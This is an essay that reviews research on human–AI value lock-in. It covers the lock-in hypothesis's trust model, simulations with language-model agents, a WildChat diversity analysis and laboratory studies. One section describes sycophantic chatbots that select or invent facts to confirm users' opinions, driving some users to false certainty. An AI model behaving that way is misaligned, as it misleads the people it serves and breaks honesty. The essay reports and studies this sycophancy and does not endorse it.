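# Human–AI Value Lock-in as a Direction for Alignment Research

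## What is human–AI value lock-in, and why might it matter?

Human–AI value lock-in is a possible effect of language models on the societies that use them, in which currently common beliefs and values become entrenched because people and models keep learning them from each other. A language model is a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and its developers build it from human writing and judgements. Its answers influence the people who read them, and those people then supply the writing and judgements for the next model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed that this cycle, the human–AI feedback loop, can entrench views whether or not they are true or good. They supported this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. The idea belongs to alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems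 act in line with human intentions and values. It raises a problem for that field because a model that faithfully reflects current values might help keep them from changing.

### How a view goes round the loop

Human views enter a model at two stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so the model becomes likely to produce opinions that appear often in that text. In preference learning, which comes afterwards, people compare answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answers they marked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judges' own opinions influence their choices, so if most of them find a certain moral remark sensible, the model will produce that remark more often. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *ProgressGym*,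 an earlier paper that Qiu led, that RLHF therefore also picks up the moral blind spots of its time.

Models in turn influence people through ordinary use. People draft essays with models, search with them and ask them for advice, and Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which each of these uses influenced people's opinions. They add, fairly, that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible. The loop is complete when the developer trains the next version on new text and judgements, some of which come from people the previous version influenced. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information, and the loop depends on all three roles.

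Suppose 60 in 100 parents believe that a ten-year-old should not walk to school alone (the numbers here are invented). What parents write leans that way, and so do the judges, who tend to mark the cautious answer as better. The model's usual answer is therefore to wait a year or two. Parents who already agreed feel confirmed, and a few of the other 40, who never had a strong view, come to share the belief, bringing the count to, say, 68. These parents go on to write on forums and in school newsletters and to rate chatbot answers, which completes one turn of the loop.

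In the next round, the developer gathers new text and judgements, in which the majority is larger and more confident. The new model trained on them gives the cautious answer more often and with fewer qualifications. To parents, this looks like confirmation from an independent, well-informed source, and the count rises to 75. Nobody has checked accident records or asked what children gain from the walk. The count rose from 60 to 75 because parents treated their own opinion as new evidence each time the model repeated it to them.

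Qiu and colleagues trace the double counting to two mistakes. Developers treat human judgements as a source of truth that the model has not influenced, and users treat the model as an objective third party. The count does not have to keep climbing, because parents may trust their neighbours more than a chatbot, or a journalist may publish the accident figures. Qiu and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how much trust it takes for the loop to outweigh such influences.

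### What counts as lock-in

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs is dominant and persistent, while the alternatives dwindle until they are marginal or gone. They define it more narrowly elsewhere in the paper, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief in the mathematical section and as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population in the conclusion. A population that permanently settled on the view that the Earth goes round the Sun would be locked in under the first definition but not the last. The first definition is more useful because it leaves open whether a given case of lock-in is bad, so anyone who thinks it is has to say why.

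The paper describes two kinds of bad case. Where there is an objective truth, a population may converge on a falsehood, such as geocentrism, the belief that the Sun and the planets circle the Earth. Where there is none, it may converge on something harmful, such as slavery or racism. (Many philosophers would say that the wrongness of slavery *is* an objective truth, but the distinction is useful without settling that.) A false belief about planets can be corrected by observation, and anyone with a telescope can make more observations. No instrument can show that slavery is wrong, so its opponents had to persuade people, which is harder if minority opinions have already become rare. Geocentrism and legal slavery both took hold without computers and both eventually lost their dominance, so they are better examples of entrenchment than of permanence.

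Discussions of lock-in often conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is about diversity loss, a measured fall in the variety of ideas in a group. Qiu and colleagues use diversity loss as an early sign of lock-in but state that it is a weaker condition. It can reverse, and it isn't always bad. For example, a country where nobody defends slavery any more has less variety of opinion than it had when many people did.

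Lock-in among today's users is a larger claim. It means one set of views has become dominant among the people who use these models, and stays dominant even when good contrary evidence or arguments are available. The lock-in could last five years or fifty, since the paper's main definition sets no minimum duration.

Writers on the long-term future consider lock-in on a much larger scale. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, did not use the word, but described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He thought it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), compares society to hot glass that people can still shape but that may cool and set. Formation Research, a small nonprofit that studies lock-in risk, applies the word to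 any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, and worries about the harmful ones. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The paper is concerned with lock-in that lasts at least millions of years.

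The mechanism they describe is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), not a chatbot that echoes its users. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such an institution could store its founding values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, and could start up an untouched copy of the original system whenever it suspected that the working ones had drifted. A drop in the variety of chatbot conversations is direct evidence of diversity loss, weak evidence of lock-in among users, and almost no evidence that this kind of institutional lock-in is coming.

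The scales could still be connected. If people set up long-lived AI institutions after the loop has narrowed their views, they will build those narrow views into the institutions. But this connection depends on people setting up such institutions as well as on the loop.

### Echo chambers and model collapse

Qiu and colleagues see the closest precedent in recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post for each user. The worry is that these systems create echo chambers, repeatedly recommending content with a single agreeable view until the user's opinions harden. The paper lists randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, as well as studies that found the opposite, and reports that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

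It is hard to say how much this should lower one's confidence in the language-model feedback loop, because recommenders and language models adapt to users differently. A recommender tailors its choices to each user, so people fear that it will polarise users. Developers mostly tune a language model to the preferences of all its users together, so the fear is that users' views will converge. A null result on polarisation therefore doesn't rule out convergence. It does show that researchers can study a plausible feedback effect extensively without establishing how large it is.

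The authors think that tailoring language models to individual users would merely replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user, since lock-in can occur with any number of participants in their mathematical model. They are right about individuals, though in the same model an echo chamber with one user needs much stronger mutual trust to lock in than one with a hundred. Their claim is less clearly right about society. If a million people were each stuck in a different opinion, they would be badly off, but no set of views would be dominant and the alternatives would all still exist.

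Model collapse is the decline in a model's performance when developers train it on text that models have generated. Both model collapse and the human–AI loop involve a model's output entering training data, but only the loop requires someone to change their mind, and the model may be improving at every measurable task while that happens. Filtering all machine-written text out of the training data would prevent model collapse, but it would not remove the forum posts in the example above, because the parents wrote them themselves.

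### Why a freeze might be a catastrophe

In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, a 2024 application for research funding, Qiu makes an argument in four steps, each of which relies on an assumption: human values have improved enormously over the past thousand years, present values still contain serious errors, AI could freeze them where they are, and a permanent freeze would be "(asymptotically) as bad as extinction, and potentially worse".

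The claim about the past assumes that moral progress exists, so that the abolition of slavery was an improvement and not just a change. Most people will accept that example, but the general claim is less certain, because any generation that judges its ancestors by its own values will rank itself highest. *ProgressGym* has this problem too. Qiu and colleagues write that they make no prior assumption about the direction of progress, yet two of their three benchmarks give higher scores for closeness to the values of later centuries, which amounts to assuming that later is better.

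In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, the economist Robin Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has played a large part in driving the change. If technology and competition were the main causes, there is less reason to expect the next change to be for the better. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, a change few would now call progress. But the rest of Qiu's argument requires only a weaker premise, that people have sometimes corrected grave moral mistakes and could do so again.

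The best-supported premise is that present values contain errors. Qiu points to confusion about consciousness and the foundations of ethics, and it would be strange if ours were the first generation with nothing left to correct. The premise assumes that values can be wrong, so someone who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false would have to restate it, perhaps as the claim that people would give up some of their present values if they thought longer and knew more. The appeal to earlier generations' mistakes also relies on the premise about progress, so a reader who rejected that premise would need other grounds for thinking that present values contain errors.

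Most of the disagreement is about the freeze itself. Qiu argues that even today's models could cause it, since they already work as writers, teachers and romantic partners and measurably affect opinion. But that effect can also work against a freeze. Qiu's application mentions models that talk conspiracy theorists out of their beliefs, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* lists fact-checking and model abilities that do not come from human data as forces against lock-in. In a later proposal, *Operationalizing value lock-in from frontier AI systems*, Qiu and Chugh put the uncertainty about the probability at more than a factor of ten.

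Permanence is even harder to defend. Values have never stayed the same for long, and Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations change their values even though they are roughly immortal, as does software. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls MacAskill's pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity contentious. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out later stability, since a roulette ball is also wildly unpredictable until it settles into a slot. He argues that advanced AI could end each of the usual sources of change: leaders die, successors disagree with them, rivals invade, and inventions upset the order. This is a good reply, but it concerns AI that holds power or serves those who do. Finnveden and colleagues, who make the most detailed case for permanence, mostly claim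 that it is feasible, not that it is likely. Neither argument gives a reason to think that a feedback loop between chatbots and their users would last forever with nobody enforcing it.

The claim that lock-in could be as bad as extinction assumes that the future could be very long and very good, and that a future with today's values would capture almost none of that good. If the locked-in future were instead worth half of the best one available, extinction would be twice as great a loss. Qiu's "potentially worse" also requires present suffering to continue on a scale that outweighs everything good, which is possible if we are badly wrong about which beings can suffer. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that it is not completely clear what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,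 argues that concern about extinction holds up under many more moral theories than concern about a future that levels off too early. Someone can think extinction is terrible simply because everybody dies, but would have to care a great deal about achieving a much better future than today's to think that levelling off is equally terrible.

Much of the worry does not depend on that comparison. A false belief about medicine or a cruel custom does harm if it survives thirty years longer than it otherwise would, even if it does not last forever. In a plain-language summary written for a machine-learning conference in 2025, Qiu and colleagues warn that more uniform thinking could hinder innovation and critical thought and make widespread mistakes harder to correct. They do not mention extinction.

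## How could the feedback loop entrench a false belief?

To explain how a population could become certain of something false, Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a belief is an estimate of a single number, such as the accident risk on the walk to school. In every round, each of N agents takes one measurement of the true number. Each measurement is off by independent random noise and is as likely to be too high as too low. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements, which is what it would believe if it relied on nothing else. The precision of this belief, the model's measure of confidence, is proportional to the number of measurements.

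Agents also hear each other's beliefs. Each agent forms an aggregate belief by combining its private belief with what others reported in the previous round, weighting each report by its stated precision. If my estimate rests on 10 measurements and a stranger's rests on 30, I should move three-quarters of the way towards the stranger's and be as confident as someone with 40 measurements. This is the correct Bayesian update if the sources are independent. But if 5 of the stranger's 30 measurements were originally mine, I have counted them twice. I can't tell, because agents report only their aggregate beliefs, not the underlying measurements.

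The trust matrix, W, is a table of numbers saying how much weight each agent gives to every other agent's report. A 0 means that the agent ignores the report, a 1 means that the agent takes its stated precision at face value, and a number in between means a discount. (Numbers above 1 are possible too, for agents who trust someone else more than themselves.) If p lists the agents' private precisions and q their aggregate ones, confidence grows by the rule

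q(next round) = p(next round) + W × q(this round)

and a matching rule carries the estimates along. The second term makes the loop, since all the confidence of this round goes into the next one, multiplied by W.

### When double counting runs away

Now suppose one agent is an AI and the other N−1 are its users, who talk only to the AI. The AI weights each user's report by λ₁, which represents the strength of preference learning, and each user weights the AI's report by λ₂. Because users treat the AI as an independent source, they count their own evidence again when it comes back in the AI's answers.

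It helps to follow one piece of evidence round the loop. The AI takes it in at weight λ₁, and then N−1 users each take it from the AI at weight λ₂. One round trip therefore multiplies its total weight among the users by (N−1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the repeats die away, and if it is above 1, they grow without limit. With 100 users and one AI (N = 101), the change comes at a trust of 0.10 on both sides:

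| λ₁ and λ₂ | (N−1)λ₁λ₂ | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Beliefs converge on the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Beliefs converge on the truth, with too much confidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Beliefs settle on a wrong value |

At 0.09, the repeats add up to at most a little over four times the original evidence. Qiu and colleagues did 15 numerical runs each for products of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and got the same three results.

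Qiu and colleagues' general theorem covers any pattern of trust. It uses ρ, the spectral radius of the trust matrix W, which is the factor by which repeated multiplication by W makes confidence grow per round in the long run. If ρ is below 1, every agent's belief converges on the truth with probability 1. If ρ is above 1, at least one agent's belief has probability 0 of converging on the truth. For one AI and its users, ρ is the square root of (N−1)λ₁λ₂, because a round trip between them takes two rounds, and when ρ is above 1, every agent's belief has probability 0 of converging on the truth. They also extend this result to users with different levels of trust and to trust that changes slowly, provided the total stays above the threshold.

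The theorem as printed mistakenly refers to the private mean, which is the average of an agent's own measurements and always converges on the truth, whatever the AI does. The theorem should clearly refer to the aggregate belief, which is what the proof is about.

### How false is the false belief?

Under the theorem, the error stops shrinking above the threshold, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the error that remains. A probability 0 of reaching the truth doesn't by itself mean that this error is large, because even a very good estimate with continuous noise has probability 0 of being exactly right after a finite number of measurements.

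Unrolling the model's equations round by round gives a measurement from round r a weight proportional to ρ^(−r). (In the published proof the weights shrink faster, apparently because of an algebra error, but its conclusion still holds.) With both trusts at 0.11, ρ is 1.1, so each round counts for about 9% less than the one before. The first 7 rounds carry about half of the total weight, and the first 24 carry about 90%. Averaging the noise over 101 agents with these weights leaves a typical final error of about 3% of the noise in one measurement. A user who ignored the AI would need more than 1,200 rounds of measuring to match that accuracy.

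In this example, the population settles on a value that is false but very close to the truth, and becomes far too confident in it. After 100 rounds, the agents have made 10,100 measurements in total, but each user is as confident as if the belief rested on about 830,000 measurements, and the AI is as confident as if it rested on more than 8 million. The AI's stated margin of error is about 80 times too small.

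That overconfidence matters when the early evidence is bad. Suppose that for the first 24 rounds every measurement of the accident risk is too high by the same amount, perhaps because newspapers report accidents but not safe arrivals. About 90% of that excess would stay in the population's estimate forever. Without the loop, the excess would shrink as unbiased measurements accumulated. The loop also keeps the estimate from following real changes in the risk. If the town builds a crossing after round 24 and the real risk halves, the final estimate falls by only about 5%. I think the model is better read as describing a population that stops learning, where how false the final belief is depends on what the population happened to learn first.

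Lock-in also depends on trust staying high. If both trusts dropped from 0.11 to 0.09 after round 100, the inflated old evidence would lose a tenth of its weight every round, and about 65 rounds later it would account for only half of the AI's belief. A modest loss of trust would therefore reverse a lock-in that is supposed to be irreversible in this model. A fact-checker could free the whole population from the false belief by persuading people that the AI was repeating their own views back to them, though supplying one more measurement after round 100 would achieve almost nothing.

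### Does the threshold describe real trust?

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak, because a hundred users and an AI can discount each other's reports almost tenfold and still reach lock-in. In a footnote, they add that the condition may not hold in very large groups, because people trust each member less as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. This caveat is important because if the AI's total trust in its users is fixed at 1, however many there are, then λ₁ is 1/(N−1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning each user would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also leave open how the loop interacts with fact-checking and other forces that counteract it.

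A rival model limits trust in this way from the start. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard DeGroot model of social learning, in which people repeatedly average the opinions around them with weights that add up to 1. Confidence can't keep compounding, because a matrix of such weights always has a spectral radius of exactly 1. Each person receives one signal about the truth at the start, and an AI then trains on the population's beliefs and feeds a summary back. The population always reaches a consensus, and the paper examines how far that consensus lies from the plain average of everyone's signals.

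In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the AI can make the consensus more or less accurate. If it updates slowly, its developer can choose training weights that improve learning across a wide range of social networks, but if it updates too quickly, no choice of weights does so, because the AI keeps retraining on beliefs it has just shaped. They agree that the loop is dangerous, but in their model the danger depends on its speed, and a slow loop can leave people better informed than no AI at all.

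### Routes to a larger error

In the lock-in model, the error is in how the measurements are weighted, not in the measurements themselves. The error can be much larger if the AI also influences which evidence people see. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this for a single user. (Kleiman-Weiner also co-wrote the lock-in paper.) The user starts undecided between two hypotheses. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot either reports a randomly chosen fact or, with some probability, picks or invents whatever best supports that opinion. The user updates by Bayes' theorem and assumes the chatbot is impartial.

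One study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at several levels of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false hypothesis. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half of them did. Even a 10% rate of sycophancy detectably raised that share. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a chatbot can still mislead users by choosing which facts to present. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

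*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes the harm from sycophancy to the same mistake that drives the lock-in model. The user treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although the chatbot produced it on the assumption that the user was right. Even an unbiased user can be misled this way. But sycophancy alone doesn't produce a collective belief. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some users became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, depending on which way they first leaned. To lock a whole population into one view, something would have to make most of its members lean the same way.

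Language models can make the same mistake of treating repeated reports as new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested two small language models by giving them a piece of evidence and then eight reports that only repeated it. Even after ordinary training on the task, the models' answers shifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to raise confidence from 50% to 73% without new evidence. Training the models to track where each report came from cut the shift by 89–91%, and they still responded to new observations. But the method relies on labels showing which report derives from which, and a parent's forum post has no label saying that the opinion came from a chatbot.

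### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also looked for lock-in among language models playing people. They used 100 agents, all running GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave each a written opinion. The topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views: whether public discourse has become stupider since Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that they believed to be an expert but that took its views from them. They then revised their opinions according to a preset level of trust in the authority.

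A stronger model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposed stances. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, which lasted 200 rounds, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended clustered tightly around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the agents converged on an extreme across eight runs and different starting distributions.

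The agents had little chance to do anything else. They received no new evidence during the run, so nothing could correct them. The paper lists adding new evidence as future work. Their instructions were to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. The extremes are also milder than they sound. One end of the Ginsburg scale was the view that staying on the Court was a personal choice that doesn't diminish her legacy.

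In an earlier version, simulated users edited a shared list of 100 statements after talking to an AI tutor. In two of three runs, the list collapsed into a single topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus in the other. The collapse stopped happening when Qiu and colleagues removed a rule that cut the list back to 100 items each round. They concluded that the rule had caused it, dropped the design, and published the failure.

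### Whose belief wins?

If the loop entrenches what people already believe, the final opinion should depend on the initial ones. The agents might instead have drifted towards whatever GPT-4.1-nano tends to favour. In one of the paper's side experiments, agents that followed Bayes' rule started at 0.5 on whether Barack Obama was a good president, consulted a language model as their authority, and ended at 0.89. There was no initial majority to amplify, so the drift probably came from the language model.

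*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In its experiments, 20 agents run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash exchanged written opinions for 80 rounds, with no authority. The agents usually reached a consensus, but it had little to do with their initial opinions. Groups that began with a large majority in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, groups drifted towards support instead. Predictions of the final stance (for, neutral or against) based on the initial opinions and the network were right 32% of the time, about as often as guesses would be.

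A similar result appears for factual claims. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight fairly small models revise their confidence after hearing from a peer, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules. Populations based on four of the eight models became confident of false claims regardless of the network's structure, because each exchange slightly raised average confidence and the increases accumulated. This is almost the reverse of the lock-in model, where the trust matrix alone determines the outcome and the agents have no leanings of their own.

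Initial opinions do sometimes decide the outcome. In *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026), agents answered multiple-choice questions and then saw only how many of their peers had chosen each answer. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, groups that began mostly right ended on the right answer 71–100% of the time, and groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Raising the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the lock-in hypothesis. The results may differ from those for the Gemini agents because these agents saw only a headcount, which lets a model's own leanings influence the outcome less than an exchange of arguments does.

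*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a 2026 paper on simulating large groups of agents, discusses a comparable threshold from De Marzo, Castellano and García. Each agent adopts the majority view with a probability that depends on a "majority force", and a lasting consensus requires this force to exceed 1. According to the paper, very large groups fail to agree because agents find it harder to spot a narrow majority in a long list of opinions.

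A fall in diversity among agents is weak evidence for a human–AI loop. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of models talk for up to 1,000 rounds. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings stayed narrow, and none of 13 remedies reliably helped. The range levelled off similarly when a single model talked to itself, with no other agent to agree with, and human discussions on the same topics were more varied. Similar wording also doesn't imply similar opinions. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) showed agents a feed of their peers' posts for six rounds. The wording became slightly more alike in both sets of models tested, but the loss of minority opinions was clear only in the smaller models.

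All of this concerns models, and people change their minds differently. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, showed them comments from r/ChangeMyView, and asked again. They then had six language models predict each person's answers. From demographic details and personality traits alone, all six failed to reproduce either the initial opinions or the changes. When given the person's real initial opinion, five of the six were right on average, but missed individual answers by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People mostly kept their opinion and occasionally changed it a lot, whereas the models predicted smaller, more frequent changes, and most of them predicted a drift towards neutral.

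This drift is contrary to the extremes that Qiu and colleagues found, so we can't assume that simulations always exaggerate lock-in. But the models did tolerably well only when they started from a real person's opinion. In a simulation of many rounds, such as the 200 that the Ginsburg agents went through, that is true of the first round at best. After that, the agents revise opinions that a model has written, and Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can build up as the simulation moves away from its human starting point.

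## Do real conversations show the loop at work?

Qiu and colleagues also studied real users, because simulated ones can't settle the question. They analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to share their chats. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. They removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, since most of these came from people using the site as a free back end for their own software. If the loop exists, the ideas in users' own messages should become less varied over time, and the decline should speed up when a new version of the model is released.

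### From chats to a diversity score

A small language model first listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", separately for the user and the chatbot. A clustering program then arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, from specific concepts at the tips, through broader clusters, to a single cluster containing everything at the root. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Most of the tests use only these "value-laden" concepts.

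The main measure, lineage diversity, starts from two concepts picked at random and the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and C the number in that cluster, then

lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log(T)

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. "Abortion" and "euthanasia" might share a cluster of 100 concepts about medical ethics, which makes T/C equal to 100. "Abortion" and "import tariffs" might share only the root, which makes T/C equal to 1. A set of messages scores 0.5 if every pair of concepts is like the first, 1 if every pair is like the second, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

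Exact repeats have a very large effect on the score because the formula averages before it takes the logarithm. If one concept makes up 10% of all mentions and the rest never repeat and are unrelated, about 99% of pairs have nothing in common, yet the score is again 0.5. If that concept grows to 14% of mentions, perhaps because of an election, the score drops to about 0.43. A fall in lineage diversity can therefore mean that everyone's interests have narrowed or that one subject is in the news. Qiu and colleagues partly guard against this by repeating their tests with other measures.

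### A bend at the version switches

The study tested two hypotheses. The first is that diversity falls over time, which could happen for many reasons unrelated to the loop. The second, more specific hypothesis is that the trend turns abruptly downward at each version switch, when the site replaced one GPT version with a newer one.

The test of the second hypothesis uses a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes where they meet. Most other influences on what people type, such as the growth of the user base, change gradually and should bend the curve gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of the switch suggests that the switch caused it. A downward bend doesn't necessarily mean that diversity fell, because the curve would also bend downward if diversity kept rising but more slowly.

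The data gave the first hypothesis little support. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but that this wouldn't explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts. If the loop was narrowing the views of GPT-3.5-turbo users, something else increased diversity by more than the loop reduced it.

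The second hypothesis had more support than the first. Three version switches had enough data around them, and the trend in the main measure bent downward at all three. The table gives the results for value-laden concepts on three of the measures. Depth diversity depends on how high the shared clusters are in the tree, and topic entropy depends on how evenly the concepts are spread across broad topics. Results shown without a p-value are significant at the 5% level.

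| Measure | Switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Per-user regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity | Down | Down | Down | Down (p = 0.07) |
| Depth diversity | Down | Down | Down (p = 0.41) | Down (p = 0.98) |
| Topic entropy | Down | Down | Up (p = 0.06) | Down |

The last column comes from a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the same person's concepts became less varied after each switch than the passage of time alone would predict, controlling for factors including language, conversation length and how long the person had been using the site. They ran six versions of the regression with different measures and filters. All six coefficients were negative, but only two were significant, those for topic entropy and for a measure of how much conversations overlap in topic.

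The six negative coefficients are far from six independent results, because the regressions reuse many of the same conversations. The coefficient for depth diversity was also practically zero. The regression on the main measure covered 181 people. The authors call the per-user results "moderate support", which seems slightly generous to me.

### Why might the trend bend?

Even if the bends are real, they show at most that changing the model changed what people typed. The loop also requires that the new model had this effect *because* it had learned from its predecessor's users. But a new version differs from the old one in many other ways. It may write better code, give longer answers or refuse more political questions. If it declined to discuss abortion, users would soon stop asking, and the variety of value-laden concepts could fall without anyone changing their mind. Separating these explanations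 would require two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent users, and WildChat has no such pair.

A switch might also change who uses the site. Qiu and colleagues have several replies. Rival companies' releases didn't coincide with the version switches. The site usually switched later than OpenAI's public release, so publicity about a new version shouldn't produce a bend on the exact day the site switched. The per-user regressions compare people with themselves, and they test for a lasting change, which rules out a brief rush to try the new model as the explanation. These are good replies, but the last two rely on the regressions, which fell short of significance on the main measure. None of the replies addresses changes in the model's style or ability.

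*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives independent reason to worry about the mix of users. It compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot conversations as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did, mainly because people who joined later had different habits. WildChat was heavily skewed towards expert users and automated requests, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of self-selection bias. Between March 2023 and August 2024, requests to generate text also grew from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations, and simple look-ups fell by half. A gradual change of this kind wouldn't produce a sudden bend, but it makes a smooth background harder to assume.

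When Qiu and colleagues put the suspected automated conversations back into the data, support for both hypotheses became stronger. A script has no opinions to change, so at least some of what the measure picks up in the unfiltered data has nothing to do with influence on people. The filter would also miss any automated request that didn't share its opening with enough others.

The diversity score also measures the topics people discuss rather than their beliefs about them. In an example that the researchers gave the concept-extracting model, a user asks whether any government has ever studied "reality shifting", the supposed ability to move one's mind into another reality. The sample answer lists "reality shifting", "government" and related concepts such as "conspiracy theory". The list would be the same whether the user was a believer or a sceptic. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion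 debate likewise contribute the same concept. A country could therefore score low even if its people argued fiercely about one question, and score high even if they agreed about everything, as long as they discussed many subjects. *The convergence paradox*, an essay on AI and creativity, argues more generally that collective diversity is a statistic about a set of texts, from which people can't infer facts about individual minds.

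Qiu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the result early-stage evidence, warn that kink designs based on dates are vulnerable to confounders, and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". In their plain-language summary, they go further and suggest that the interaction could be making "our collective thoughts more uniform over time".

No replication appears to have been published, though the data for one exist. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbot response times, the largest public release of WildChat runs to July 2025 and covers several later OpenAI models. However, Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of automated requests in the later part of the data. An experiment would be better. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that randomly alters a chatbot's answers, which would at least show whether the answers themselves narrow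 people's ideas. For now, I'd treat the WildChat result as a good reason to run that experiment and as weak evidence for the loop.

### What happens to people in experiments

The laboratory evidence is cleaner, though it concerns much simpler judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% of arrays "more sad". A second group then did the task while seeing the classifier's answers. Their rate of "more sad" rose from 50% beforehand to 56% on average and 61% by the final block. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for each array, so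 they had picked up its bias and weren't merely deferring to it.

The bias did not grow when other people took the classifier's place. Part of the difference was that participants picked up less of the classifier's bias when they thought it was a person. The rest came from how the classifier learned. It reproduced a 3% tilt towards "more sad" when trained on otherwise correct answers, but chose "more sad" every time when trained on random answers with the same tilt, because it had no other pattern to learn. This suggests that the risk is greatest where human answers are inconsistent, as they often are on moral questions.

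But Glickman and Sharot ran only one turn of the loop, from people to a classifier to other people, and didn't retrain the classifier on the second group. The classifier also learned the task from a few thousand human answers, whereas a language model learns from many other sources. And people who interacted with an accurate AI became more accurate, so the effect works in both directions.

A shared bias may not last. In the first group, the tilt towards "more sad" shrank from 57% in the first block to 52% afterwards, without any intervention. Something similar happened in the Music Lab experiment, where people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs while seeing how often others had downloaded them. Early luck made some songs popular, but a later reanalysis found that popularity moved closer to the songs' real appeal as choices accumulated. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems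 Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran a similar experiment on populations of language-model agents and found them generally more prone to herding than people and less able to correct themselves. The results for people are somewhat reassuring, but most people can't check a claim about medicine or foreign policy as easily as they can listen to a song and form their own opinion.

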